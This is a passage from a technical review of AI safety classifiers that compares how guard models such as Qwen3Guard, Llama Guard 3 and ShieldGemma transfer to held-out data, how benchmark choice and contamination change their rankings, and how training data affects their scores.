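| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources | Accuracy, familiar sources | Accuracy, held-out sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 | 89.2 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 | 89.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 | 88.2 | 84.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 | 88.6 | 83.9 |
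| RouteGuard 8B | 91.5 | 66.3 | 89.2 | 87.1 |

On data sources included in their training, the four fine-tuned guard models have F1 scores less than one point apart, with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard slightly ahead of Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. On held-out sources, Qwen3Guard scores almost 30 points lower than they do. A team that chose a guard model by its score on a random split would not have seen this gap.

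### Why accuracy hid the fall

Accuracy stayed above 80% because most of the held-out texts are harmless. Mo and colleagues don't report the exact base rate, but their figures limit it to a narrow range. If a system has accuracy a and F1 score F, the share of all texts that it correctly flags is

F(1 − a) / (2(1 − F)).

ShieldGemma correctly flagged 15.4% of the held-out texts as unsafe, so at least that share must be unsafe. The larger Qwen3Guard correctly flagged only 5.4%. It misclassified 18.6% of the texts, including every unsafe text it missed, so at most 24% (5.4% + 18.6%) are unsafe. On the familiar sources, the same reasoning and GuardZoo's total of 16,423 unsafe texts give an unsafe share of about 58% to 60%.

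A program that flagged nothing would therefore be 76% to 85% accurate on the held-out sources. The next table shows what the reported scores would mean for 1,000 held-out texts if 200 of them were unsafe.

| System | Unsafe texts caught | Unsafe texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54 | 146 | 40 | 81.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 149 | 51 | 101 | 84.8% |
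| ShieldGemma 9B | 154 | 46 | 115 | 83.9% |
| RouteGuard 8B | 127 | 73 | 56 | 87.1% |
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 200 | 0 | 80.0% |

Qwen3Guard catches 95 fewer unsafe texts than Llama Guard 3 but flags 61 fewer harmless ones, so its accuracy is only about three points lower. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, while F1 leaves out the harmless texts that a system correctly passes.

### How much of the fall is poor transfer?

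The lower base rate of harmful examples in the held-out sources would have reduced F1 on its own. If Llama Guard 3 had kept the recall and false-positive rate it had on familiar sources, its F1 on the held-out ones would have been between about 60 and 70, and it scored 66.1. The same range applies to ShieldGemma, which scored 65.6. Their drops of about 25 points are therefore not clear evidence of poor transfer.

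The larger Qwen3Guard's performance fell by much more than the base rate can explain. Its recall was at least about 96% on familiar sources and at most 35% on the held-out ones. It flagged no more than about 14% of the held-out texts, although a guard model trained on mostly unsafe texts might be expected to flag too much elsewhere. Mo and colleagues report no AUPRC, so it is unclear how much a lower threshold would have helped.

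The team had relabelled all nine sources under one policy, so differing definitions explain less of this fall than of most drops between datasets. Differences between the texts probably explain most of the rest. The training sources consist largely of provocative questions, synthetic prompts and records of AI agents, whereas ToxicChat contains ordinary users' messages and the OpenAI set contains passages of web text. Mo and colleagues report one score for the two held-out sources combined, with ToxicChat supplying three-quarters of the texts, so we can't tell which source was harder to classify.

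Two held-out sources are also a small sample of the data a guard model might be used on. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a classifier's accuracy on a dataset's official test set was between 1 and 25 points higher when it had trained on the rest of that dataset, so a different pair of held-out sources might have changed the ranking of guard models in GuardZoo. The GuardZoo results also don't show how much scores vary between training runs, so the smaller Qwen3Guard's lead over the larger one may be due to chance.

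### Sending texts to specialised classifiers

Mo and colleagues blame "task interference". An agent that deletes emails without permission and a user who posts a racist joke both count as unsafe, but for unrelated reasons, and a single model has to learn both rules. Their remedy, RouteGuard, divides the work between a router and five small expert classifiers.

The router is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard that predicts which fields of harm might apply to a conversation: agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct or social risks. Social risks include hate speech, sexual content, politics and misinformation. If the router predicts no field, RouteGuard labels the text safe without running any expert. Otherwise, the expert for each predicted field outputs a list of the specific categories it detects, and RouteGuard combines the lists. If every list is empty, RouteGuard also labels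 the text safe. Each expert is a fine-tuned Qwen3Guard with only 0.6 billion parameters.

On the held-out sources, the largest RouteGuard had an F1 of 66.3, far above the 36.9 of a single Qwen3Guard with an equally large base model and the same training sources. But it was only 0.2 points ahead of Llama Guard 3, which is also a single model. With perhaps 1,300 unsafe texts in the test, that difference is too small to show which model is better. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 instead of Qwen3Guard therefore helped about as much as RouteGuard's design did. Mo and colleagues did not build a RouteGuard from Llama Guard 3, which would have shown whether combining the two changes improves F1 further.

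RouteGuard was better than Llama Guard 3 at naming the kind of harm in held-out texts. Its category F1 was 53.0, compared with 46.4 for Llama Guard 3, when pooled over all unsafe texts, and 30.4 compared with 28.9 when each of the 15 categories counted equally. RouteGuard scored 71.0 on the second measure on sources included in its training, so it too lost much of its ability to name categories. Some of this loss may come from categories such as agent safety, which are probably rare in ToxicChat and the OpenAI set but still count for a fifteenth of the average each.

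Specialised experts may not be the reason for the better F1. On familiar sources, the small experts were much better than the single 8-billion-parameter model at classifying agent-safety problems (94.4 against 83.1), but worse at classifying social risks (70.7 against 74.2). Social risks include hate speech and sexual content, which one would expect to be the most common harms in the held-out sources.

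The router is a more likely explanation. It decides which of five fields apply, if any, which is simpler than choosing among 15 categories, but any unsafe text it passes as safe is missed. When Mo and colleagues kept the same experts but tried four other routers, F1 on the held-out sources ranged from 29.5 to 54.1. The lowest score came from a router that copied the fields of the most similar training texts, a method that depends on the training data containing similar text.

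### Can fine-tuning narrow a guard model?

Qwen3Guard was already a finished guard model when Mo and colleagues fine-tuned it, and it scored much higher on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set before the fine-tuning than after. The table compares its earlier scores, which Lek and colleagues measured using the datasets' original labels, with those from GuardZoo.

| Guard model | Before, ToxicChat | Before, OpenAI set | After, both sets together |
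|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 68.9 | 68.5 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 | 79.1 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.3 | 78.9 | 65.6 |

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives almost the same strict-mode scores (68.9 and 68.8), and its loose-mode scores are above 80 on both sets. The F1 score for two sets combined always lies between their separate scores, so the untuned Qwen3Guard would have scored close to 69 on the combined sets in strict mode. Fine-tuning on seven other sources seems to have lowered its score by about 32 points. Llama Guard 3's later score is within its earlier range, and ShieldGemma's is slightly below its own.

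This comparison is rough because the labels changed. GuardZoo uses its own policy and labels whole conversations, whereas ToxicChat's original label applies to the user's message. A new policy can change many labels. For example, a quarter of the OpenAI set's harmful labels conflicted with the policy of Ovalle and colleagues. The versions of ToxicChat also differ, and so do their base rates. Qwen3Guard no longer has a strict or a loose mode once it is fine-tuned to answer in GuardZoo's 15 categories.

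Even so, the new labels alone are unlikely to have almost halved Qwen3Guard's score, because Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma both scored about 66 on the same labels. Mo and colleagues did not test the untuned Qwen3Guard on the held-out texts with GuardZoo's labels. They tested untuned guard models only on the sources used in training, where fine-tuning raised the larger Qwen3Guard's F1 from 80.2 to 91.3.

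Other results also suggest that a classifier can fit its training sources too closely. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3Guard models on one field of harm after another, the models became worse at naming categories. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) trained probes on six of seven benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, using nine language models. Some probes optimised a boundary between safe and unsafe texts, while others used the difference between the two groups' average activations. The optimised boundary was better on benchmarks used in training, but the two methods tied on held-out ones, with a pooled ROC AUC of 0.889. The difference in averages was clearly better on ToxicChat (0.877 against 0.799) and slightly worse on BeaverTails.

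Training on other sources doesn't always lead to such low scores on ToxicChat and the OpenAI set. WildGuard was trained mostly on synthetic prompts, yet its F1 was above 70 on both in the Qwen Team's tests. Whether a guard model becomes narrower may depend on the model it starts from, how it is trained to answer and how long the fine-tuning lasts, but GuardZoo's results don't separate the effects of these factors.

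### Overlap with undisclosed training data

A source is held out only if it was absent from every stage of training. Mo and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning but not the data that Meta, Google and the Qwen Team had used earlier. The Qwen Team says its 1.19 million training samples mix human-annotated and synthetic data but doesn't list the source datasets. If ToxicChat was among them, Qwen3Guard's scores before fine-tuning would be too high, and part of the apparent drop afterwards would come from forgetting test examples it had been trained on.

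Benchmark contamination, the use of test data in training, is often accidental. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains that developers collect text from websites that host benchmarks. People also paste benchmark questions into chatbots, and the logs become training data. The book lists WildChat among the datasets that overlap with safety tests.

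In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) searched the training data of their Polish safety classifier for texts from six public benchmarks. The data contained 899 of the 900 texts in PL-Guard, which had looked like an ideal test. The classifier's F1 for detecting unsafe texts was 0.997 on PL-Guard, but between 0.56 and 0.67 on four other benchmarks after they removed any matching texts. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, because the benchmarks also differ in task and difficulty, but the team rightly excluded PL-Guard from its results. They could not search the training data of rival guard models, so the remaining benchmarks were "merely presumed held-out" for those models.

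A smaller overlap may matter much less. The paper on *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a guard model for Russian and English, reports that the model's training data overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts from Aegis 2.0, 3.2% of ToxicChat and 0.42% of the OpenAI set. The developers had tried to remove Aegis 2.0's test texts before training, but part of the process looked only for exact copies of whole messages. Dropping 199 exact matches from the Aegis 2.0 test changed F1 only from 0.8229 to 0.8230, and the strictest filter lowered it to 0.809. The largest change on ToxicChat was 0.017.

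These small changes are reassuring for one guard model, but they don't rule out larger effects in others that saw the test texts more often or with the same labels. The search also missed translations, finding a 27.1% overlap with a Russian set of attacks on chatbots but only 0.07% with the English version of the same texts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* also warns that the training data of a later NVIDIA guard model come partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlap with that dataset's test texts. That model had the highest F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts among the 15 guard models compared, though by only about a point.

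Outsiders can't search undisclosed training data for test examples, so they usually test a model on altered or new ones. A lower score on these does not prove contamination, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on public prompts but 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. This gap may indicate contamination, but the new prompts may also have been harder.

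## Does the choice of benchmark change which detector comes first?

The ranking of detectors has depended on the test set since the first guard model was released. In 2023, Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with the OpenAI endpoint and Perspective API on four sets of texts. The table shows their AUPRC scores.

| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI endpoint | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
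| Llama Guard's own prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Llama Guard's own responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |

Llama Guard led OpenAI's moderation endpoint by about 18 points on data labelled under Llama Guard's own policy and by 4 points on ToxicChat, whose labels follow neither company's policy. The endpoint led by one point on OpenAI's data. Much of Llama Guard's lead on its own prompts comes from subjects the endpoint was not designed to cover. On illegal weapons, for which the endpoint has no category, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.798 and the endpoint's was 0.035. The gap was much smaller on violence and hate, which both policies cover (0.857 against 0.666).

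The order on OpenAI's data also depended on Llama Guard's instructions. With its original policy, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837. Replacing that policy with OpenAI's categories raised it to 0.847, and adding two to four examples per category raised it to 0.872, above the endpoint's 0.856. A team could have reported either system as the better one on the same 1,680 texts. The paper gives no margin of error, and the 0.009 gap between the endpoint and Llama Guard without the examples could easily be due to chance on a set of this size.

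### Thirteen guard models on six datasets

Lek and colleagues make a much larger comparison, of thirteen guard models on six datasets. The table shows F1 at a threshold of 0.5, with each model's rank in brackets for the three datasets compared below. Three of the six datasets (ToxicChat, the OpenAI set and XSTest) test prompt classification, and the other three test response classification.

| Guard model | ToxicChat | OpenAI set | XSTest | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest-Response | Average |
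|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 77.6 (1) | 75.1 (4) | 88.8 | 93.0 | 82.2 (5) | 92.8 | 84.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 70.6 (4) | 72.6 (7) | 94.6 | 92.4 | 84.1 (4) | 94.7 | 84.8 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 76.8 (2) | 77.5 (3) | 86.7 | 92.4 | 77.1 (7) | 88.9 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68.9 (6) | 68.5 (8) | 90.8 | 89.7 | 86.6 (2) | 92.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 69.0 (5) | 68.3 (9) | 89.7 | 89.6 | 86.7 (1) | 91.6 | 82.5 |
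| Granite Guardian 5B | 72.8 (3) | 73.0 (6) | 85.5 | 91.6 | 81.1 (6) | 90.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 64.4 (8) | 66.1 (10) | 85.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 (3) | 88.6 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.0 (9) | 79.1 (1) | 88.4 | 88.6 | 67.8 (11) | 90.4 | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 51.2 (10) | 73.7 (5) | 83.4 | 87.6 | 69.8 (9) | 89.0 | 75.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 68.3 (7) | 78.9 (2) | 82.0 | 62.7 | 68.8 (10) | 86.7 | 74.6 |
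| Granite Guardian 2B | 37.9 (11) | 60.2 (11) | 79.9 | 89.1 | 74.6 (8) | 79.1 | 70.1 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 30.2 (12) | 50.9 (12) | 41.2 | 28.2 | 28.5 (12) | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 17.0 (13) | 16.2 (13) | 70.8 | 26.2 | 25.2 (13) | 56.4 | 35.3 |

Four guard models each come first on at least one dataset. Llama Guard 3 is first on the OpenAI set, ninth on ToxicChat and eleventh on BeaverTails. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard is first on BeaverTails and ninth on the OpenAI set. An operator who saw results for only one of these datasets could choose a guard model that ranks near the bottom on another.

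The smallest and largest ShieldGemma models take the last two places on all six datasets, but they come first and second on PHTest, which Lek and colleagues report separately. PHTest contains only harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The largest ShieldGemma model correctly passes 98.0% of them, while WildGuard passes 77.0%. A program that never flagged anything would score 100%, so PHTest is useful only alongside a measure of recall.

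### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For n guard models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Llama Guard 3 is ninth on ToxicChat and first on the OpenAI set, so its d is 8 and it adds 64 to the sum. All thirteen models together give a sum of 166, and n(n² − 1) is 13 × 168 = 2,184, so

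ρ = 1 − 6 × 166 / 2,184 = 0.54.

The next table repeats this calculation for each pair of the three datasets. The last two columns use ranks by AUPRC, and ranks by F1 without the two ShieldGemma models that come last.

| Pair of datasets | Σd² | ρ by F1 | ρ by AUPRC | ρ by F1, eleven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat and OpenAI set | 166 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| ToxicChat and BeaverTails | 130 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
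| OpenAI set and BeaverTails | 364 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −0.65 |

Detector rankings by F1 on the OpenAI set and BeaverTails are unrelated. The choice of threshold causes part of this disagreement, since the correlation rises to 0.40 when F1 is replaced with AUPRC, which does not depend on a single threshold. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranks ninth on the OpenAI set by F1 but third by AUPRC. The threshold does not explain why Llama Guard 3 ranks second on the OpenAI set by AUPRC but eleventh on ToxicChat.

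Lek and colleagues treat both ToxicChat and the OpenAI set as prompts, but the ranking of detectors on ToxicChat is closer to the ranking on BeaverTails, where the guard models judge responses, than to the ranking on the OpenAI set. The other two response sets also agree with ToxicChat better than the OpenAI set does, whether detectors are ranked by F1 or AUPRC. This may be partly because the OpenAI set is actually web text. But ToxicChat's ranking by F1 also correlates less with XSTest, which does consist of prompts (0.70), than with SafeRLHF, which consists of responses (0.89). The type of text is therefore only one cause of disagreement between benchmarks, and different detectors may come first on two benchmarks that share a label such as "prompt classification".

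A benchmark's origin can affect the ranking of detectors more than its task does. XSTest and XSTest-Response use the same prompts but test different tasks, and their rankings are almost the same (correlation 0.94). BeaverTails and SafeRLHF also share their questions, but their rankings have a correlation of only 0.71.

### How far to trust these correlations

Thirteen models are too few for precise correlations. If they were a random sample of guard models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.54, and from about 0.14 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.64. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance.

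Three of the models are sizes of Qwen3Guard and three are sizes of ShieldGemma, so a quirk of either family counts three times. Keeping only the best model by average F1 from each of the seven families changes the three correlations to −0.32, 0.39 and −0.96. The last would mean that the OpenAI set and BeaverTails rank the families in nearly opposite orders.

However, correlations among seven models can be very misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for AI agents, compared how well models recognise safe behaviour with how safely they act. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.64 among seven models and 0.02 among eighteen. The correlations from Lek and colleagues' table are good evidence that rankings differ between datasets, but weak evidence of how much they would differ for another group of guard models.

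Training data may also affect the rankings. WildGuard ranks first on XSTest-Response, which its own developers made. Several companies don't disclose their training data, so some guard models may have been trained on test texts.

A detector's settings can also change which one comes first. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which they call its best-performing variant. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard model from Alibaba, reports that switching the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode raises its F1 from 63.7 to 81.3 on ToxicChat and from 68.1 to 81.1 on the OpenAI set. Either loose-mode score would come first in Lek and colleagues' table. Over the same six datasets, the paper's scores for Qwen3Guard average 80.4 in strict mode and 86.7 in loose mode, and the loose-mode average is also above LLaDA-Guard's 84.9. The comparison is rough because the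 two teams may have prepared the datasets differently, but the choice of mode may well have decided which guard model came first overall.

Even the score of a single model on a single dataset can vary widely between papers. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 80.5 for the largest ShieldGemma on the OpenAI set, compared with 50.9 in Lek and colleagues' table. This gap of about 30 points is larger than most differences between guard models. A different threshold could explain it, because ShieldGemma's developers report F1 at the best threshold for each test set, and Zaratiana and colleagues may have used such a figure. The two papers may also have used different instructions or averaged F1 differently.

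### How an average picks the winner

Papers usually name a winner by averaging over datasets. In Lek and colleagues' comparison, LLaDA-Guard has the best average F1, 0.08 points ahead of WildGuard. WildGuard comes first if we leave out any one of ToxicChat, the OpenAI set or SafeRLHF, but leaving out any one of the other three doesn't change the leader. The average also counts XSTest's prompts twice, once alone and once with responses, and WildGuard is first both times. By average AUPRC, the largest Qwen3Guard is first.

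LLaDA-Guard's lead over WildGuard is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The paper reports LLaDA-Guard's F1 on BeaverTails as 82.2 in the main results but 83.3 in an appendix. This discrepancy changes its average by 0.18 points, more than twice the lead.

The prompt scores in *YuFeng-XGuard* show how much the choice of datasets can affect which detector comes first. The paper compares sixteen systems, counting Qwen3Guard's two modes separately, on ten datasets. Each row of the table below averages a different selection of these scores.

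| Datasets averaged | First | Average F1 | Second | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 82.8 | YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 82.5 |
| All except S-Eval and an over-refusal benchmark | PolyGuard 7B | 87.2 | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86.7 |
| WildGuardMix, ToxicChat and XSTest | Qwen3Guard 8B, loose mode | 85.2 | Qwen3Guard 4B, loose mode | 84.7 |
| WildGuardMix and XSTest | WildGuard 7B | 91.1 | YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 90.5 |

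PolyGuard here is a multilingual guard model, not the POLY-GUARD benchmark. The first row uses the average that Alibaba's team reports. S-Eval is a good candidate to leave out, because it was a main source of YuFeng-XGuard's training data and supplied its policy. Removing it alone would not change the winner, because YuFeng-XGuard also has an unusually large lead on the over-refusal benchmark (41.9 against 10.3 for PolyGuard).

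The three datasets in the third row are the ones Artificial Analysis used in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. The firm tested guard models, moderation services and two general language models on 7,232 prompts. About 70% of the prompts come from ToxicChat and only 6% from XSTest, but the headline score weights the three datasets equally. This keeps ToxicChat from dominating the result, but it also makes XSTest's 450 hand-written prompts count as much as ToxicChat's 5,083 messages from real users. Either weighting can be reasonable, but an operator whose traffic resembles ToxicChat would want that dataset to count for more.

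Artificial Analysis did not score responses, although WildGuardMix includes them, so its average does not measure how well guard models classify responses. The firm concludes that no single guard model is best, because the choice depends on how serious each kind of error is and on the time and money available.

It also published the instructions for every model. Its instructions for Granite Guardian list jailbreak attempts among the things to block, but those for gpt-oss-safeguard do not mention them. ToxicChat counts jailbreaks as toxic, so gpt-oss-safeguard could lose points there for following its policy correctly.

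### GuardBench and datasets with only harmful texts

Adding more datasets does not remove the problem. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 40 datasets, 28 of which contain English prompts. It excludes collections of social media posts and datasets labelled by automated tools, including RealToxicityPrompts. Nineteen of the 28 prompt datasets contain only harmful texts, so *GuardBench* reports recall for those and F1 for the other nine.

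The next table averages their results for three guard models. Aegis-Guard-Defensive is NVIDIA's stricter early classifier, which *GuardBench* calls Llama Guard Defensive.

| Prompt datasets averaged | Aegis-Guard-Defensive | MD-Judge | Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 with only harmful texts (recall) | 89.9 | 86.4 | 80.2 |
| 9 with both kinds (F1) | 70.1 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| The same 9 without ToxicChat (F1) | 71.6 | 71.2 | 73.9 |

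Each row has a different winner. Aegis-Guard-Defensive benefits from datasets that contain only harmful texts, where false positives are impossible. MD-Judge leads on the nine mixed datasets largely because of ToxicChat, and its developers used the training half of that dataset. Llama Guard 2 leads on the other eight. Each dataset has equal weight here, so a set of 40 prompts on controversial topics counts as much as one of 3,269 prompts. Bassani and Sanchez found no clear winner for prompts and warned against drawing broad conclusions from good results on datasets with only harmful texts.

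The wording of the policy had a larger effect than the choice between these guard models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, averaged an F1 of 63.3 on the nine mixed datasets with its developers' moderation instructions. With MD-Judge's policy, it averaged 74.3, higher than all three guard models in the table. The two policies cover much of the same content but differ in wording and structure. On ToxicChat, switching to MD-Judge's policy raised Mistral's F1 from 41.5 to 67.1.

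The choice of dataset mattered less for conversations. Excluding Mistral with the borrowed policy, MD-Judge had the highest F1 on six of GuardBench's eight English conversation datasets. MD-Judge was trained on one of the six, BeaverTails, but its lead on the other five is reasonable evidence that it was the best of the remaining detectors at classifying conversations.

An average can also influence how developers design a guard model. GLiGuard, a small classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, predicts whether a prompt is safe and which kinds of harm it contains. Zaratiana and colleagues tested several rules for combining these predictions and chose the one with the highest average F1 on five prompt datasets. This rule classifies a prompt as unsafe if either prediction indicates harm.

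The rule raised F1 by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, both of which contain only harmful prompts, but lowered it by 4.0 on the OpenAI set. On the three datasets that also contain harmless prompts, where false positives are possible, GLiGuard averaged 80.6 with the rule and would have averaged 82.0 without it. Leaving out the two harmful-only datasets would have moved NemoGuard from fifth place to first in the comparison.

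### When the order is stable

Detectors whose scores differ widely usually keep the same order when the benchmark changes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general language models as moderators on about 200 texts from each of seven datasets. Leaving out any one dataset did not change the order of the five models in the main ranking. Their average macro F1 scores were far apart, at 82.4, 79.3, 73.3, 63.9 and 44.3, so removing one dataset was very unlikely to change the order. This is a weaker test than comparing separate datasets, because the averages share most of their data.

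Studies that rank chatbots by safety find a similar pattern to those that rank detectors. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six chatbots using twelve versions of the instructions for the language model that judged their answers. The order stayed much the same, with the safest and least safe in place, but some in the middle changed places. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), one middle-ranked model out of thirteen moved across nine positions depending on the benchmark and scoring method.

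Lek and colleagues' table fits this pattern at the bottom, where two ShieldGemma models are always last, but not at the top. The six best guard models have averages within three points of one another, but their ToxicChat scores differ by almost nine points, so changing the dataset can easily reverse their order.

### What a fair comparison must report

Readers need to know which text each detector classified and whether its input also included the other side of the conversation. Hu reports this for every dataset in a single table, along with the original labels, which of them count as harmful, and the balance between harmful and non-harmful examples. A comparison of detectors should also include the policy behind the labels and the exact policy in each detector's instructions, since the two may differ.

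Readers need each test set's base rate to interpret precision and F1. Hu's samples are about half harmful, which makes the results easier to compare but does not represent ordinary traffic. Reporting recall and the false-positive rate separately lets an operator estimate precision at its own base rate. A comparison should also include how each threshold or mode was chosen, and on which texts.

Any average should come with the results for each dataset. An operator can then ignore datasets that don't resemble its traffic and see whether a detector's lead depends on a single dataset.

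Each score also needs a margin of error. For recall, the margin depends on the number of harmful texts, which can be small even in a large dataset. If the true recall is R, the number of harmful texts needed to estimate it within five percentage points with 95% confidence is about

n = 1.96² × R(1 − R) / 0.05².

For a recall of 80%, n is 246 harmful texts. If 7% of texts are harmful, as in ToxicChat, a random sample needs about 246 / 0.07 = 3,500 texts to contain that many on average. Some samples will contain fewer by chance, so a team would need about 3,900 texts to be 95% sure of having 246 harmful ones. If recall might be as low as 50%, where the uncertainty is greatest, n rises to 385, which requires about 5,500 texts on average. If only 1% of texts were harmful, a recall of 80% would require about 24,600.

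ToxicChat's test half has about 360 toxic messages, which just meets this standard and gives a margin of error of about four points at a recall of 80%. XSTest-Response has only 78 harmful responses, so its margin is about nine points. Several guard models near the top of Lek and colleagues' table differ from one another by less than that on XSTest-Response.

Testing two detectors on the same texts gives a more precise comparison than testing them on separate samples, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the difference in recall. If, of 360 harmful texts, detector A catches 20 that B misses and B catches 10 that A misses, A's recall is 2.8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 3.0 points. A's lead could therefore be due to chance, but a moderately larger test might show whether it is. With separate samples of 360 texts and recalls near 80%, the margin would be almost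 six points.

F1 has no equally simple formula, but researchers can estimate its uncertainty with a bootstrap. They draw texts from the test set at random, with replacement, to make a new sample as large as the original, and then recalculate every detector's F1 on it. After repeating this a thousand times or more, they can report how often each pair of detectors changes places, much as *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* reports reversals between chatbots. If two detectors change places in 40% of the samples, there is little reason to prefer either based on that test. A bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from having a limited number of texts, so a detector that leads in every sample from one dataset may still come ninth on another.

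## Do broader training data, reasoning or a different training objective improve transfer?

Developers have tried to make guard models transfer better by broadening the training data, having the model reason before its verdict, and changing what it learns to predict. Even a small change in the data can have a large effect. Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard several times, leaving out one part of its training data each time. When they left out the 1,888 prompts from public chat logs, about 2% of the training items, its F1 on ToxicChat fell from 70.8 to 60.5.

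### What each part of the training data adds

The table shows F1 after each omission. The public benchmarks are five sets of prompts and four sets of responses.

| Left out | Prompts, public benchmarks | Prompts, WildGuardMix | Responses, public benchmarks | Responses, WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 75.4 |
| Synthetic jailbreak-style prompts | 84.6 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 73.9 |
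| Synthetic direct requests | 83.6 | 89.8 | 81.3 | 75.5 |
| Prompts from chat logs | 83.9 | 88.7 | 81.9 | 76.5 |
| Prompts written by annotators | 84.8 | 86.8 | 76.4 | 74.7 |

Each omission from the training mixture lowered both averages on the public benchmarks, so the broad mixture helped. But the benefit of the chat logs was almost entirely on one test set, ToxicChat. Leaving them out lowered the average over the five public prompt benchmarks by 2.2 points, or 11 points in total, and ToxicChat accounted for 10.3 of those.

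ToxicChat is also not a fully held-out source for WildGuard. One of the two chat logs in WildGuard's training data, LMSYS-Chat-1M, comes from the group that ran the Vicuna demo, where ToxicChat's prompts were collected. OpenAI's moderation endpoint labelled the chat-log prompts for harm, although it had an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat in the same tests. WildGuard therefore probably gained more from training on real users' writing than from accurate labels.

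Leaving out the annotators' prompts lowered the average score on the public response benchmarks by 6 points, even though these prompts have no responses attached. The prompts may have helped because they share questions with the benchmarks. Some come from the same Anthropic collections as most of the questions in BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, two of the four response benchmarks. If so, the gain would not carry over to new questions.

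When Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA built up their classifier's training in stages, correct labels for the task improved its performance far more than variety in the training data. Average F1 across two prompt sets and two response sets rose from 0.653 to 0.816, a gain of 16.3 points. Labelling responses separately added 13.4 points, finer harm categories 1.6, synthetic refusals 0.5, and dialogues about staying on topic 0.8.

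The finer categories, which include malware, fraud and unauthorised advice, raised F1 on XSTest-Response by 5.8 points but lowered it on the OpenAI set by 3.0. OpenAI's policy does not cover these harms, so a classifier trained to flag them will probably flag more texts that OpenAI's annotators labelled harmless.

In the dialogues about staying on topic, a chatbot has a set task and rules about what it may discuss, and the classifier learns to spot messages that break those rules. Training on only 1,080 of these dialogues raised F1 on the OpenAI set by 4.0 points. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the classifier on four kinds of harm described only in its instructions: financial, legal and medical advice, and requests for explicit images. The dialogues raised F1 on all four, by 1.5 to 7.3 points. This suggests that training on many different rules helps a guard model apply a new policy. The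 evidence is limited because the test prompts were synthetic and the training policy already had a category for unauthorised advice.

### Labels from live traffic

An operator can avoid a mismatch between sources by labelling its own traffic, but harm is so rare there that most of the labels in a random sample would be "harmless". Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current classifier helps to choose the texts that people label next. In a test of the method, they started with 6,000 labelled public texts and repeated these steps three times:

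1. Train a classifier on the labelled texts.
2. Use it to score 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic.
3. Choose about 2,000 of these, some at random, some with high scores and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
4. Have people label the chosen texts, and add them to the training data.

About 40% of the texts chosen in this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% in a random sample. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, so 2,000 labels would yield about 37 examples instead of two. Training on the chosen texts raised the classifier's AUPRC on live traffic more than training on random samples did in every category. Markov and colleagues report improvements of up to tenfold for rare categories.

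The random part of the selection is still necessary because the other two rules will miss any kind of harm that the classifier scores very low. Perspective's filter could keep politely worded harm from ToxicChat's annotators in a similar way.

### Training that discourages source-specific clues

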